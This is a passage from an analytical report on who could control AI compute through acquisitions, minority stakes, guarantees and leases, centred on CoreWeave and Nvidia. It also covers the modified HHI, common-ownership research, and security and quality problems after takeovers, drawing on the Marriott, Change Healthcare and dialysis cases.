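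Market prices largely determine who would use these rights, and holders of CoreWeave's discounted bonds would welcome repayment. If the holders of a third of CoreWeave's debt could demand repayment and did so, the buyer would need almost $16 billion in cash on top of the price of the shares. Lenders with a claim on chips and on Meta's payments have less reason to demand repayment, as long as Meta remains a customer.

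In late 2026, most customers could not rent the same chips more cheaply elsewhere, so leaving would not have saved them money. CoreWeave's two price rises add up to 37.5%, so a customer with an older contract would probably pay more under a new one. A customer might still leave if a competitor bought its provider. Anthropic, for instance, would have reason to worry if OpenAI acquired Nscale, because OpenAI could learn how much compute Anthropic was using and when. Losing a large customer could put the loans that depend on its payments at risk.

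### How growth dilutes the share

A large share of AI compute shrinks quickly if its owner stops buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That fits Epoch AI's finding that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, because a stock built from steadily growing sales eventually grows as fast as the sales do.

If the world's stock of AI compute grows *g*-fold while a buyer adds nothing, the buyer's share *s* falls to *s*/*g*. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 20% share falls to 8% after one year and 3.2% after two. The buyer's contribution to the HHI falls from 400 to 64 in the first year.

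Buying slowly has the same effect. A buyer who acquires 10% of AI compute now and another 10% a year later, without otherwise adding chips, ends up with 14%, because the first 10% has shrunk to 4% of the total.

To keep 20% of a stock that grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents, the buyer must increase its holdings from 4 million to 10 million. It has to buy 6 million, a fifth of all the new compute in the world. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would need to buy 2 million in the first year.

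Three rough methods give similar costs for standing still:

- At New Carlisle's $50,000 each, 6 million H100-equivalents would cost $300 billion. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and a year of such progress would lower the bill to about $230 billion.
- Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and a fifth of that is $200 billion.
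- CoreWeave doubled its active power in the first nine months of 2026, which roughly matches the growth of the world's stock. It plans to spend $37–39 billion this year to keep a share of about 4%. Scaling that up to 20% gives about $180 billion.

Some of CoreWeave's spending is for capacity that will open later, so the last estimate may be somewhat high. Still, keeping the share would probably cost more each year than it would cost to buy the three biggest firms discussed above. Nebius alone expects to spend about $27 billion this year and $40–45 billion in 2027.

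Customer contracts make the dilution worse for a buyer who wants the chips for itself, and waiting for the contracts to end does not help if the buyer has stopped investing. If customers have reserved two-thirds of its 20% share under contracts that expire evenly over five years, it can use 6.7 percentage points on the first day. A year later, 47% of its chips are free instead of 33%, but its total share has fallen to 8%, so it can use only 3.7 points. The year after, it can use 1.9.

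An old fleet may fall behind faster than rated speed suggests. Using an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute measured by rated speed grew 2.6-fold. A buyer who started with 20% of that capacity and added nothing would have had just over 4% after a year. Older chips still earn money, however, so a buyer interested in income could do well even with a shrinking share. CoreWeave reported that rental prices for its Ampere and Hopper chips, two earlier Nvidia generations, rose 30–50% in a single quarter.

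### Getting enough new chips

A fifth of the world's new compute would be hard for one buyer to obtain, because Google and Amazon use or rent out most of the chips they design. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world's stock. If they make up the same share of new sales, a buyer who relied on Nvidia would need about 30% of its output. Microsoft, probably Nvidia's largest customer, accounts for about 21% of its data-centre revenue.

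Nvidia could not easily make more chips. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia's inventory at the end of that year was worth $21 billion, less than a month of sales. The buyer could turn to AMD or Broadcom, but it would have to compete for their chips too.

Acquisitions might give the buyer earlier access to new chips. CoreWeave already has several racks of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, running for customers, and an acquirer would inherit CoreWeave's relationship with Nvidia. But Nvidia could give the combined company less favorable treatment once existing orders were complete.

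The buyer would also gain places to put new chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has contracted for about 2.9 gigawatts of power that it does not yet use, enough for roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the Abilene ratio and more with newer chips. If all 4.6 gigawatts under contract took two years to fill and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, CoreWeave would have about 4 million of 125 million H100-equivalents, or about 3%. Its share would therefore fall even if it used all its reserved power.

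### Smaller markets, higher ceilings

A buyer could gain a much larger share of the neocloud segment than of the world's compute. On the assumptions used for the ceiling, neoclouds owned between 2.5 and 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave had 21–34% of that. If CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined, a merger of all 16 would create a firm with up to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 42–68% of the segment. At that size, the firm would contribute between 1,800 and 4,600 points to the segment's HHI.

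This would matter less if customers could switch to a hyperscaler. A company that uses a few chips through ordinary cloud software can do that fairly easily. One that wants direct access to the machines, or does not want to rent from a company that competes with it in AI, has fewer alternatives.

National markets are small outside the US and China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, wherever its owners are based. All other countries share the remaining 18%, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. In a country with 1% of the world's compute, half of that compute is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which need less than 120 megawatts at the Abilene ratio. CoreWeave added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. But hyperscalers own part of the capacity in many countries and might not sell it.

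New projects could make some countries even more dependent on a few owners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts AI development in Europe, lists announced sites of at least a gigawatt, including two in South Korea of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt. If different companies built and owned these two, and no others of that size followed, the HHI for such sites in South Korea would be 75² + 25² = 6,250. A single takeover would then put both under one owner. Europe 2031 acknowledges that projects this large may be less likely to succeed there than in the US or Europe. Most definitions of South Korea's market would also include its smaller data centres.

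Limits on electricity supply can make a market smaller still. If a region's grid could connect only 1 gigawatt of new data centres over the next five years, a company that bought sites with 600 megawatts of those connections would decide who got most of the region's new capacity. Those sites could run about half a million H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. CoreWeave has contracts for more than 1.3 gigawatts outside the US, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. A company that acquired CoreWeave could gain a much larger share of compute in some of those countries than the roughly 4% that CoreWeave owns worldwide.

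## Can a firm control AI compute without buying the provider?

A firm can influence what happens to AI compute without owning the company that runs it. Nvidia does this on the largest scale, as the chip supplier to most neoclouds and a shareholder, customer or guarantor of several. It invested $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius, whereas buying the largest neoclouds would cost $125 billion or more. These arrangements affect whose chips the neoclouds install and how fast they grow, but give Nvidia much less say over who may use the chips.

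### Minority stakes

Nvidia has a position in at least three listed neoclouds.

| Neocloud | What Nvidia holds | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 47.2 million Class A shares, 11.5% of that class in January 2026 | A plan for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres using Nvidia's technology by 2030 |
| Nebius | 9.3%, mostly as a right to buy shares | A plan for more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030 |
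| IREN | A five-year option on up to 30 million shares at $70 each | Conditions on chip deployment and regulatory approval |

In January 2026, Nvidia paid $2 billion for 22.9 million CoreWeave shares, or about $87 each, according to *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a note by CoreWeave's lawyers, Davis Polk. Those shares made up nearly half of Nvidia's stake. AktienCheck's *Nvidias geheimes Aktiendepot* reported that Nvidia had not changed its stake by the end of September, when it was worth $4.1 billion. At CoreWeave's closing price on 25 November, the stake was worth about $2 billion.

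The 11.5% figure overstates Nvidia's voting power because CoreWeave's founders hold Class B shares that carry ten votes each. Nvidia also certified in its *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), the US form for passive holders of large stakes, that it does not hold the shares to influence control of CoreWeave. An investor seeking such influence has to file a more detailed form.

That certification covers the shares but not the contracts between the two companies. The January purchase came with a collaboration framework, under which CoreWeave intends to build 5 gigawatts of data centres on Nvidia's platform, about three times the power it now uses. Nvidia will use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings. Nvidia's money therefore helped secure a large future customer for its chips, which its votes could not have done.

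Nvidia made a similar deal with Nebius in March, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). Nvidia's 13F, a quarterly form on which large investors list their US-traded shares, showed only $329 million of Nebius. TechSpot explained that most of the stake was a warrant, a right to buy shares later, which Nvidia could not use until 11 September. At Nebius's market value in November, a 9.3% stake was worth about $3.7 billion.

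A stake of that size could obstruct a takeover of Nebius. The company is Dutch, and Dutch law lets a buyer force out the remaining shareholders only once it holds 95% of the shares. If Nvidia exercised its warrant and refused to sell, the buyer would need another legal route to full ownership.

The IREN option gives Nvidia less control. Nvidia can't vote those shares until it buys them, and exercising the option would be profitable only if IREN traded above $70. Asianet Newsable reported that IREN's shares lost 61% of their value between the start of 2026 and late November.

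Nvidia also has stakes in private neoclouds, including Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe. Its stakes in private companies of all kinds were worth $65.5 billion in the autumn, up from $22 billion in January, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. Nvidia funds smaller firms too. Chris Kapusta of GDT, a Dallas supplier of AI equipment, told Martin that Nvidia had invested in about a quarter of GDT's roughly 20 neocloud customers.

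### Promises to rent unsold capacity

Nvidia has a $6.3 billion agreement to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers. CoreWeave announced the agreement in September 2025 and said it obliges Nvidia to buy the unsold capacity until April 2032. Spread evenly over that period, that is just under $1 billion a year, or about 5% of CoreWeave's current revenue. Because other customers are waiting for CoreWeave's capacity, little is left for Nvidia to use.

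Other neoclouds have comparable contracts. Nvidia (2026) reported $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements" in its accounts to the end of July. In these agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting computing from it. The neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who will pay more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and Nvidia may receive part of the revenue from them. The total had fallen to $32 billion a quarter later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

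Some neoclouds have a minimum-revenue guarantee. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that a cluster will earn $200 million a year, in return for a quarter of any revenue above that. If customers pay $240 million, the neocloud gives Nvidia $10 million. If they pay $120 million, Nvidia pays it the remaining $80 million. Lenders can then rely on $200 million a year whatever happens to rental prices, as long as Nvidia can pay.

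Such promises help to get data centres built, but they give Nvidia access to the computing only after other customers. It would gain a large amount of capacity only if demand collapsed, when other companies could also rent chips cheaply. Its commitments under the July agreements peak at $8 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2029, about 40% of CoreWeave's current annual revenue. In a severe slump, Nvidia could therefore become one of the neoclouds' biggest customers without having bought any of them.

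Nvidia also rents compute for its own research. Its commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

### Supplier credit and the allocation of chips

Nvidia sometimes gives investment-grade customers 90 days to a year to pay for large orders. CoreWeave and most other neoclouds have weaker credit, so Nvidia helps them borrow from others instead. If certain neoclouds default on their data-centre leases, Nvidia will pay the landlords up to $3.5 billion. The neoclouds have set aside $712 million to cover part of that.

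Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio is thirty times as large and gives Nvidia more in return. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover defined parts of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion for about 4.25 gigawatts of equipment. That equipment would use 2.5 times the power CoreWeave now uses. Each guarantee starts when a phase of construction is complete, and the amount falls as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years. In exchange, the landlord, SB Energy, will allow only Nvidia's AI hardware at the site, with limited exceptions.

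Nvidia has therefore influenced which chips OpenAI will use at the site for many years, without owning or leasing it. It cannot decide which models OpenAI trains on them. By November, Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees. They would cost Nvidia money if OpenAI failed, and that failure would probably also reduce demand for its chips.

Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases of about 15 years, worth $20 billion, which it expects to pass on to other companies. This lets Nvidia choose who gets the space, as a landlord normally would. Where power is scarce, a neocloud that receives one of these leases can grow sooner than a competitor without one.

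Chip allocation may matter more than any of these contracts. Nvidia had committed $390 billion to future supplies by late October, much of it for memory, so a neocloud that needs the newest chips has few other suppliers. Nvidia can favour one customer over another by delivering to it earlier. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 45% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. That might reflect a deliberate preference for neoclouds, or neoclouds might only have ordered more.

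Daniel Newman, an analyst at Futurum, calls neoclouds Nvidia's biggest sustained bet because he expects that, unlike Google and Amazon, they will not design rival chips. But a provider can succeed without Nvidia, as TensorWave did when it won OpenAI's business with AMD's chips.

Critics see the financing as a way to create sales. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against Nvidia's shares, called it a "Wall Street stunt". Kapusta told Martin that the financing serves existing demand and that banks are slow to lend. None of GDT's neocloud customers had yet received one of the newer guarantees, though a couple were discussing them. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, argued in August that the company's systems are "fungible and durable", so other customers could use them if a partner's plans changed. Her argument is more convincing if one neocloud fails than if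 many fail at once.

### Leases that take most of a provider's output

A customer can have more practical control over compute than the provider's shareholders do. Anthropic expects to have all its contracted capacity from SpaceX in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $7.6 billion SpaceX's whole AI unit earned in its latest reported quarter.

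Rental income has led SpaceX to divert chips from its own model, Grok. Musk told employees that the company could earn more by renting chips to competitors than by using them to improve Grok, Asianet Newsable reported, citing The New York Times. In August he wrote to engineers that a company that can't pay for its GPUs must go bankrupt or "become a computer rental company". Anthropic got the chips by offering more than SpaceX thought it could earn with them, not through a shareholding in SpaceX.

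A dominant tenant can also influence what its provider builds. IREN expected to open a large block of capacity by the end of 2026 but postponed it to January, and possibly late February, partly because a customer asked for a design change. IREN had strong reasons to accept the request, since the block is contracted to bring in over $4 billion a year and its cloud business earned $200 million in its latest quarter.

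Control through a lease lasts only as long as the lease, which for Anthropic and SpaceX could end in 2027. A tenant that fills one data centre has no right to the next one unless its contract includes an option. The tenant depends on the provider too, since a company that trains its models on one provider's machines may find it difficult to move.

### Hire-and-license deals

In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer licenses a firm's technology and hires its key staff but does not buy the firm. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection in 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI. Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 was much larger.

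Groq designs inference chips and runs a cloud service on them. It granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and key members of its team moved to Nvidia. Shih wrote that the deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, resembled an acquisition, or at least a purchase of staff, though officially a licence. Nvidia still owed Groq $986 million in July, down from $3.9 billion in January, and recorded the debt as "accrued purchase consideration".

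Because the licence is non-exclusive, Groq can license the same designs to others. Groq said it would remain independent and keep operating its cloud, so Nvidia did not gain control of the chips Groq was already running. But a chip company's next product depends on its designers. If most of them leave, the company may keep its existing customers but stop being a serious competitor.

This form therefore suits a buyer that wants skills or a competitor's research. It is of little use to a buyer that wants data centres, because power connections and customer contracts stay with the original firm. The original firm also keeps its legal duties, which creates problems if the staff who performed them have left.

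### The modified HHI

The ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index treats CoreWeave and Nebius as fully separate, although Nvidia has a stake in both. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop addressed this in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), building on earlier work by Bresnahan and Salop. Their modified HHI, or MHHI, counts shared investors:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

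Here sⱼ and sₖ are the percentage market shares of firms *j* and *k*. βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm *k*'s profit that goes to investor *i*, and γᵢⱼ is the weight that firm *j*'s managers give to investor *i*'s interests.

The formula assumes that managers try to increase their shareholders' total income, including what those shareholders earn from competitors. The fraction measures how much firm *j*'s managers care about a dollar of firm *k*'s profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's. When *j* and *k* are the same firm, the fraction is 1, and these terms add up to the ordinary HHI. The terms for pairs of different firms are the amount that shared investors add.

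For example, two rivals might each have 10% of the market, with one investor owning 10% of both. The usual assumption is that control is proportional to ownership, so γ equals β. The numerator is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the holdings in one firm, so it depends on who owns the other 90%. The formula counts the pair twice, once from each firm's side, so the addition is the fraction times 200 points (2 × 10 × 10).

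| Owners of the other 90% of each firm | Bottom of the fraction | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 people with 0.001% each | about 0.01 | about 200 |
| Nine investors with 10% each | 0.1 | 20 |
| One investor with 90% | 0.82 | about 2 |

The other investors in each firm own nothing in its rival. The shared investor owns 10% in both the first and last rows, but in the first row the formula adds as many points as a full merger of the two firms would, and in the last row it adds almost nothing.

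The gap arises because the formula squares each holding, which gives small ones almost no weight, on the theory that no small shareholder can affect the managers alone. But the ninety thousand small shareholders together own nine times as much as the shared investor and could outvote it if they agreed. Core Scientific's rejection of CoreWeave shows that shareholders sometimes act together.

It is also reasonable to assume that the shared investor has no influence over either firm's managers, which gives a third answer. The investor's γ is then zero, and the formula adds nothing, regardless of who owns the remaining shares. Nvidia has certified that it does not seek to influence control of CoreWeave. If accurate, that certification would justify the assumption for Nvidia's votes.

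The uncertainty is just as large for actual neoclouds. If CoreWeave had 28% of the neocloud segment, near the middle of its estimated range, and Nebius had a quarter as much, in line with their recent revenues, the addition could be anywhere from zero, if Nvidia has no influence, to about 390 points, if its interests decide both firms' policies. CoreWeave's ten-vote shares make the upper figure implausible, but the size of the stakes alone isn't enough to calculate the right one.

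### Do shared investors raise prices?

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu brought the question wide attention with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They studied US airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same few fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard. They compared changes in each route's MHHI over 14 years with changes in ticket prices, and found that fares on the average route were about 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

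Airline ownership is not random, so the three economists also studied an event that had little to do with air travel. In 2009 BlackRock acquired Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The acquisition increased the overlap in ownership among some airlines more than among others, and prices rose more on the routes it affected most.

Critics object that the MHHI depends on market shares as well as shareholdings. If an airline becomes more popular on a route, its market share and fares may both rise, so the index will move with prices even if shareholders have no influence. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that market shares, not shareholdings, produced the correlation between the index and fares. They also found that the original study's results depended on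 how much control it assumed shareholders had while an airline was bankrupt, when creditors and the court have much of the power. Azar and his colleagues have defended their findings in a published reply.

O'Brien, who helped devise the formula, and Keith Waehrer argued in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017) that economic theory does not support using the MHHI to predict prices in this way. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson also found evidence against a large effect in the breakfast cereal industry, where companies' pricing was more consistent with maximising their own profits than with maximising their shareholders' combined profits.

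There is better evidence that shared owners might weaken competition through managers' pay. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), by Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz, found that managers' pay depended less on their firm's performance when its investors held more shares in its competitors. Such managers have less to gain from cutting costs and taking customers from other firms, so competition could weaken without any investor asking for higher prices.

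The airline dispute is only a rough guide to Nvidia, because Nvidia is a supplier to the firms it invests in and a fund manager is not. Nvidia's CoreWeave stake was worth $4.1 billion in September. If higher rental prices had raised that value by a tenth, Nvidia would have made a one-time gain of about $400 million. If the same prices had reduced its data-centre sales by 1%, it would have lost over $1 billion of revenue in a single quarter, and about $800 million of gross profit at its recent margin. Nvidia therefore has more reason to want many neoclouds that buy a lot of chips than a few that charge high rents.

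Nvidia's interests conflict with customers' interests over the choice of chips. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for equity investment, guarantees and early deliveries may hesitate to offer AMD's or Google's chips, even if they are cheaper. The MHHI for compute rental does not measure this effect, because the competition at risk is between chip designers. An investor that owned the same stakes but sold no chips, such as a private-equity fund, would fit the airline theory better.

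## What goes wrong with security and quality after a takeover?

A company that buys a provider outright becomes responsible for its security when the deal closes, but finding and fixing weaknesses in the acquired systems can take years, and intruders may already be inside. US hospitals reported data breaches about twice as often around the time of a merger as hospitals that would merge years later. Service quality can also fall, especially if the buyer's own practices are poor. Some buyers improve the firms they acquire, but there is less evidence of that.

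### Starwood: intruders who came with the purchase

In November 2015 the hotel group Marriott announced that it would buy its rival Starwood for $12.2 billion. Four days later, Starwood told customers that criminals had spent 14 months stealing payment-card details from its network. Before the deal closed in September 2016, Marriott reviewed Starwood's security, including the failures behind that theft, but it missed a second intrusion that had begun in July 2014 and was still going on.

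*In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc.*, a 2024 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a breach that Marriott discovered after a takeover. Intruders had entered through a public web server, stolen administrators' passwords and installed malicious software on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. Marriott noticed them on 7 September 2018, when its monitoring caught an attempt to export guest data. Three days later they exported more. The breach exposed 339 million customer records, including more than 5 million unencrypted passport numbers.

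The intruders had already been inside Starwood's network for about 26 months when Marriott took control. Marriott's failure was to run the network for almost 24 more months without finding them. Starwood might not have caught them sooner on its own, because the second intrusion continued even after its investigators examined the network following the card theft.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), fined Marriott £18.4 million, down from the £99 million it had first proposed. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* (2020), a law firm's summary, the regulator found fault only with the period from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, to 17 September 2018. The fine therefore did not cover Marriott's first 20 months as owner. Marriott argued that it had made proper checks around the time of the purchase. Clifford Chance (2020),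 another law firm, quotes the regulator's reply that such checks are not a "one-off" requirement, because the buyer has a continuing duty to keep the acquired systems within the law.

In the month Marriott discovered the Starwood breach, other intruders began using the logins of employees at a franchised hotel to copy guest records from Marriott's own network. They eventually reached more than 5.2 million records. Marriott settled the American charges under an FTC order that required it to set up a comprehensive security programme.

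### Change Healthcare: a rule the buyer had not yet applied

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought Change Healthcare for $13 billion in late 2022. Change passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handled about 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40% of the US total, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*.

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told senators how the attack on Change happened. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used to work remotely. The portal did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days later, encrypted Change's systems so that nobody could use them. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in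 bitcoin, but Witty could not promise that the criminals had kept no copies of the data.

Change's old technology made the damage worse. Some of its systems were 40 years old, and the attack locked the backups along with the main systems because the two weren't isolated from each other. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Witty called this the root cause of the slow recovery. Change had built those backups before UnitedHealth bought it.

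The unprotected portal is harder to blame on problems from before the purchase. UnitedHealth's policy required multifactor authentication on every system that outsiders could reach, but the portal still lacked it more than a year after the purchase. Witty said the company was investigating why. Nebraska alleges in a lawsuit that both companies knew at the time of the sale that Change's systems were outdated and vulnerable. The District Court of Lancaster County, Nebraska, let the case go ahead in its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge had to assume the allegations were true for that ruling, so they are still unproven.

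UnitedHealth's size helped after the attack. The company brought in security specialists, rebuilt Change's technology in weeks and advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers who were waiting for payments. Change might have struggled to do that as an independent company. UnitedHealth also cut Change off from its other businesses within hours, and Witty said there was no evidence that the attack had spread to them. Change would have been safer if UnitedHealth had extended its login rules to it sooner, but joining the networks sooner might have let the attack reach the whole group.

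### Integrating a compute provider, step by step

The order of the work therefore matters as much as its speed. Suppose one neocloud buys another and wants to run them as one business.

The buyer should first list everyone and everything that can log in, including contractors, suppliers and automated programs, then close the accounts nobody needs and replace the passwords and digital keys for the rest. An engineer at a neocloud may be able to reach machines that serve every customer, and a copied key works until someone revokes it. This step is urgent because people often leave after a takeover. The FTC alleged that Marriott and Starwood had many times failed to close former employees' accounts promptly.

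The buyer next needs to divide the acquired network into zones, so that a break-in at the office does not spread to the machines customers rent. Starwood had not divided its network well, so intruders could move easily between individual hotels and the corporate network. Connecting the acquired network to the buyer's own before checking it for intruders exposes both. Keeping them separate means paying for duplicate equipment and staff but creates little new danger.

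Servers in data centres usually contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets the operator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Someone who controls it can tamper with the server below the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the changes. The buyer has to find all these controllers, update their software, replace default passwords and keep them on a network that customers cannot reach. Delay is especially risky at neoclouds that give customers direct access to the hardware, because one customer could alter a machine that another rents next. The operator should check each machine's built-in software and wipe its disks between customers.

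Tenant isolation keeps one customer of a shared system from reaching another's data or programs. A provider can give each customer whole machines or use software to divide a machine among several customers, and it must also separate them on the network and in storage. Two merged neoclouds may isolate customers differently, which becomes a problem when the owner sends one firm's excess work to the other's chips. A customer who chose a provider because it never shared machines could end up on a shared one. If isolation fails, another customer might copy training data, users' questions or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

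Logs record who did what on a system and when. The buyer should start collecting them in one place on the first day, because it cannot recreate records that nobody kept. Poor logs at Starwood let the intruders go undetected for years, according to the FTC, and later prevented investigators from working out exactly what was taken.

Customer records show whose data a company holds, where it keeps that data and what it has promised. An owner who has not combined these records cannot quickly warn the right people after a breach. In May 2024 Witty estimated that the Change attack had affected "maybe a third" of Americans. The final count was about 192.7 million, more than half the population, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* in August 2025. Nebraska alleges that written notices to its residents began only in July 2024, five months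 after the attack. Endurance, the web-hosting roll-up, overcounted its subscribers by more than a tenth, so it might have had trouble listing the customers it needed to warn.

A full incident response plan comes last, but the buyer needs a rough version from the start. Someone must know who is on duty, whether the backups work, and who has the authority to disconnect a data centre. Disconnecting one is a difficult decision at a neocloud because it could interrupt a customer's training run that has cost millions of dollars. Without a plan, staff may spend the first hours of an attack looking for a manager who can approve it.

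A buyer of twenty neoclouds would have to do all this twenty times, and it would be buying new companies before it had finished integrating earlier ones. Thrasio's postponed integration mainly cost its investors and lenders money, but delays at a compute provider would also harm customers.

### Weak isolation before anyone buys

Some neoclouds may have poor security even before a takeover. In November 2026 Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI software company Databricks, wrote that some of the "top" neoclouds he had talked to did not understand the basics of tenant isolation or physical data-centre security. He had found only one that seemed secure enough to consider for work involving Databricks' customers, Asianet Newsable reported.

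Earlier that month, Nebius had said that Databricks chose its cloud after a "rigorous evaluation". That deal was for AI research, where the data may be less sensitive than customers' data, so Wendell may have had a different neocloud in mind.

Wendell's remark is one customer's opinion, based on conversations with firms he did not name, and it does not prove that anyone could break into their systems. Neoclouds' sales staff may also know less about isolation than their engineers do. But choosing cloud suppliers is part of Databricks' business, so its judgment is a reason to doubt that size or reputation makes a neocloud secure.

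If Wendell is right, a buyer of several leading neoclouds would inherit weak isolation at most of them and could not assume that any of the acquired teams knew how to fix it. A neocloud with strong isolation could extend its own methods to the firms it bought, but a private-equity fund with no technical staff would have to hire people who could fix the problem.

### How often breaches accompany mergers

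There are no published breach rates for takeovers of compute providers. The closest figures come from US hospitals, which by law must report breaches of patients' data. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched those reports from 2010 to 2022 with records of 880 deals. For each deal, Clement looked for breaches at the buyer, the seller or the acquired hospital within a year before or after the deal closed. The comparison group was hospitals whose own deals were at least two years away. This avoids a comparison with hospitals that never merge, which may differ in many other ways.

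| Type of breach | Hospitals merging later | Hospitals merging now | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.22% | 6.06% | +4.2 points | +1.1 to +7.3 |
| Hacking | 0.52% | 2.60% | +3.6 points | +0.8 to +6.4 |
| Staff misconduct or error | 2.70% | 3.46% | +0.6 points | −0.8 to +2.0 |

The estimated effects differ from the simple gaps between the groups because Clement adjusts for differences between hospitals, deals and periods. The ranges, calculated from Clement's standard errors, are wide. Mergers probably increased breaches, but the increase could be small or more than twice the original rate. Most of the increase came from hacking.

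Part of the increase came too early for integration to explain it. Clement estimates that mergers raised hacking breaches by about 2.0 points in the year before the deal closed, when the two companies' systems were still separate, and by 1.6 points in the year after. Clement proposes that news of a deal attracts criminals, who may reason that a hospital with the money to buy another can also pay a ransom. The later increase would then come from joining incompatible systems.

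The increase may also partly reflect better reporting, because lawyers and accountants checking a hospital before a sale could find breaches that would otherwise have gone unreported. Clement replies that more than a third of the early increase was ransomware, which is hard to hide because it stops a hospital from working. Better reporting could still explain some of the rest. Clement also could not directly test whether the two groups would have had similar trends without the mergers, although the trends looked similar before deals in 2018 and 2019.

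The effect was clearer for buyers (3.3 points) than for the hospitals they bought (1.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero). This is surprising if the main danger is that buyers inherit weak systems. Buyers may be more attractive to criminals because they are larger. Some breaches at acquired hospitals may also appear under the new owner's name.

The pattern also appears outside hospitals. Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, followed 5,072 listed US companies from 2004 to 2021 and found that companies making more acquisitions had more breaches. The effect depended on how dissimilar the buyer and the acquired firms were.

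These risks add up for a roll-up. If each of twenty purchases had an independent 6.06% chance of coming with a breach, the buyer would have a 71% chance of at least one. At the rate for hospitals that had not yet merged, the chance would be 48%. The real chances would not be independent, because every deal has the same buyer. Neoclouds may also have quite different breach rates from hospitals.

### When firms take on the buyer's practices

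A takeover can also lower quality without any technical failure. The best evidence comes from US dialysis. Large chains bought many small clinics, and the share of independent clinics fell from 86% to 21% over three decades.

Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, studied more than 1,200 of these purchases over twelve years, using records of nearly a million patients. They compared each clinic before and after its sale. Comparing chain-owned clinics with independent ones could mislead, because chains might choose clinics in richer areas or with sicker patients. For many outcomes, they could also follow the same patient through the change of owner.

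Acquired clinics adopted their new owners' practices. They more than doubled patients' doses of Epogen, an anaemia drug for which Medicare, the public insurer, paid a fixed amount per unit. They replaced nurses with less skilled technicians, and each employee looked after 11.7% more patients. Medicare's payments per treatment rose 6.9%.

Patients did worse on most measures. They were 4.2% more likely to be hospitalized in a given month, and new patients' survival rate fell by 1.3–2.9%, depending on the period measured. New patients were also 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list in their first year. The one clear improvement was that patients were 1.8% more likely to have enough waste cleared from their blood.

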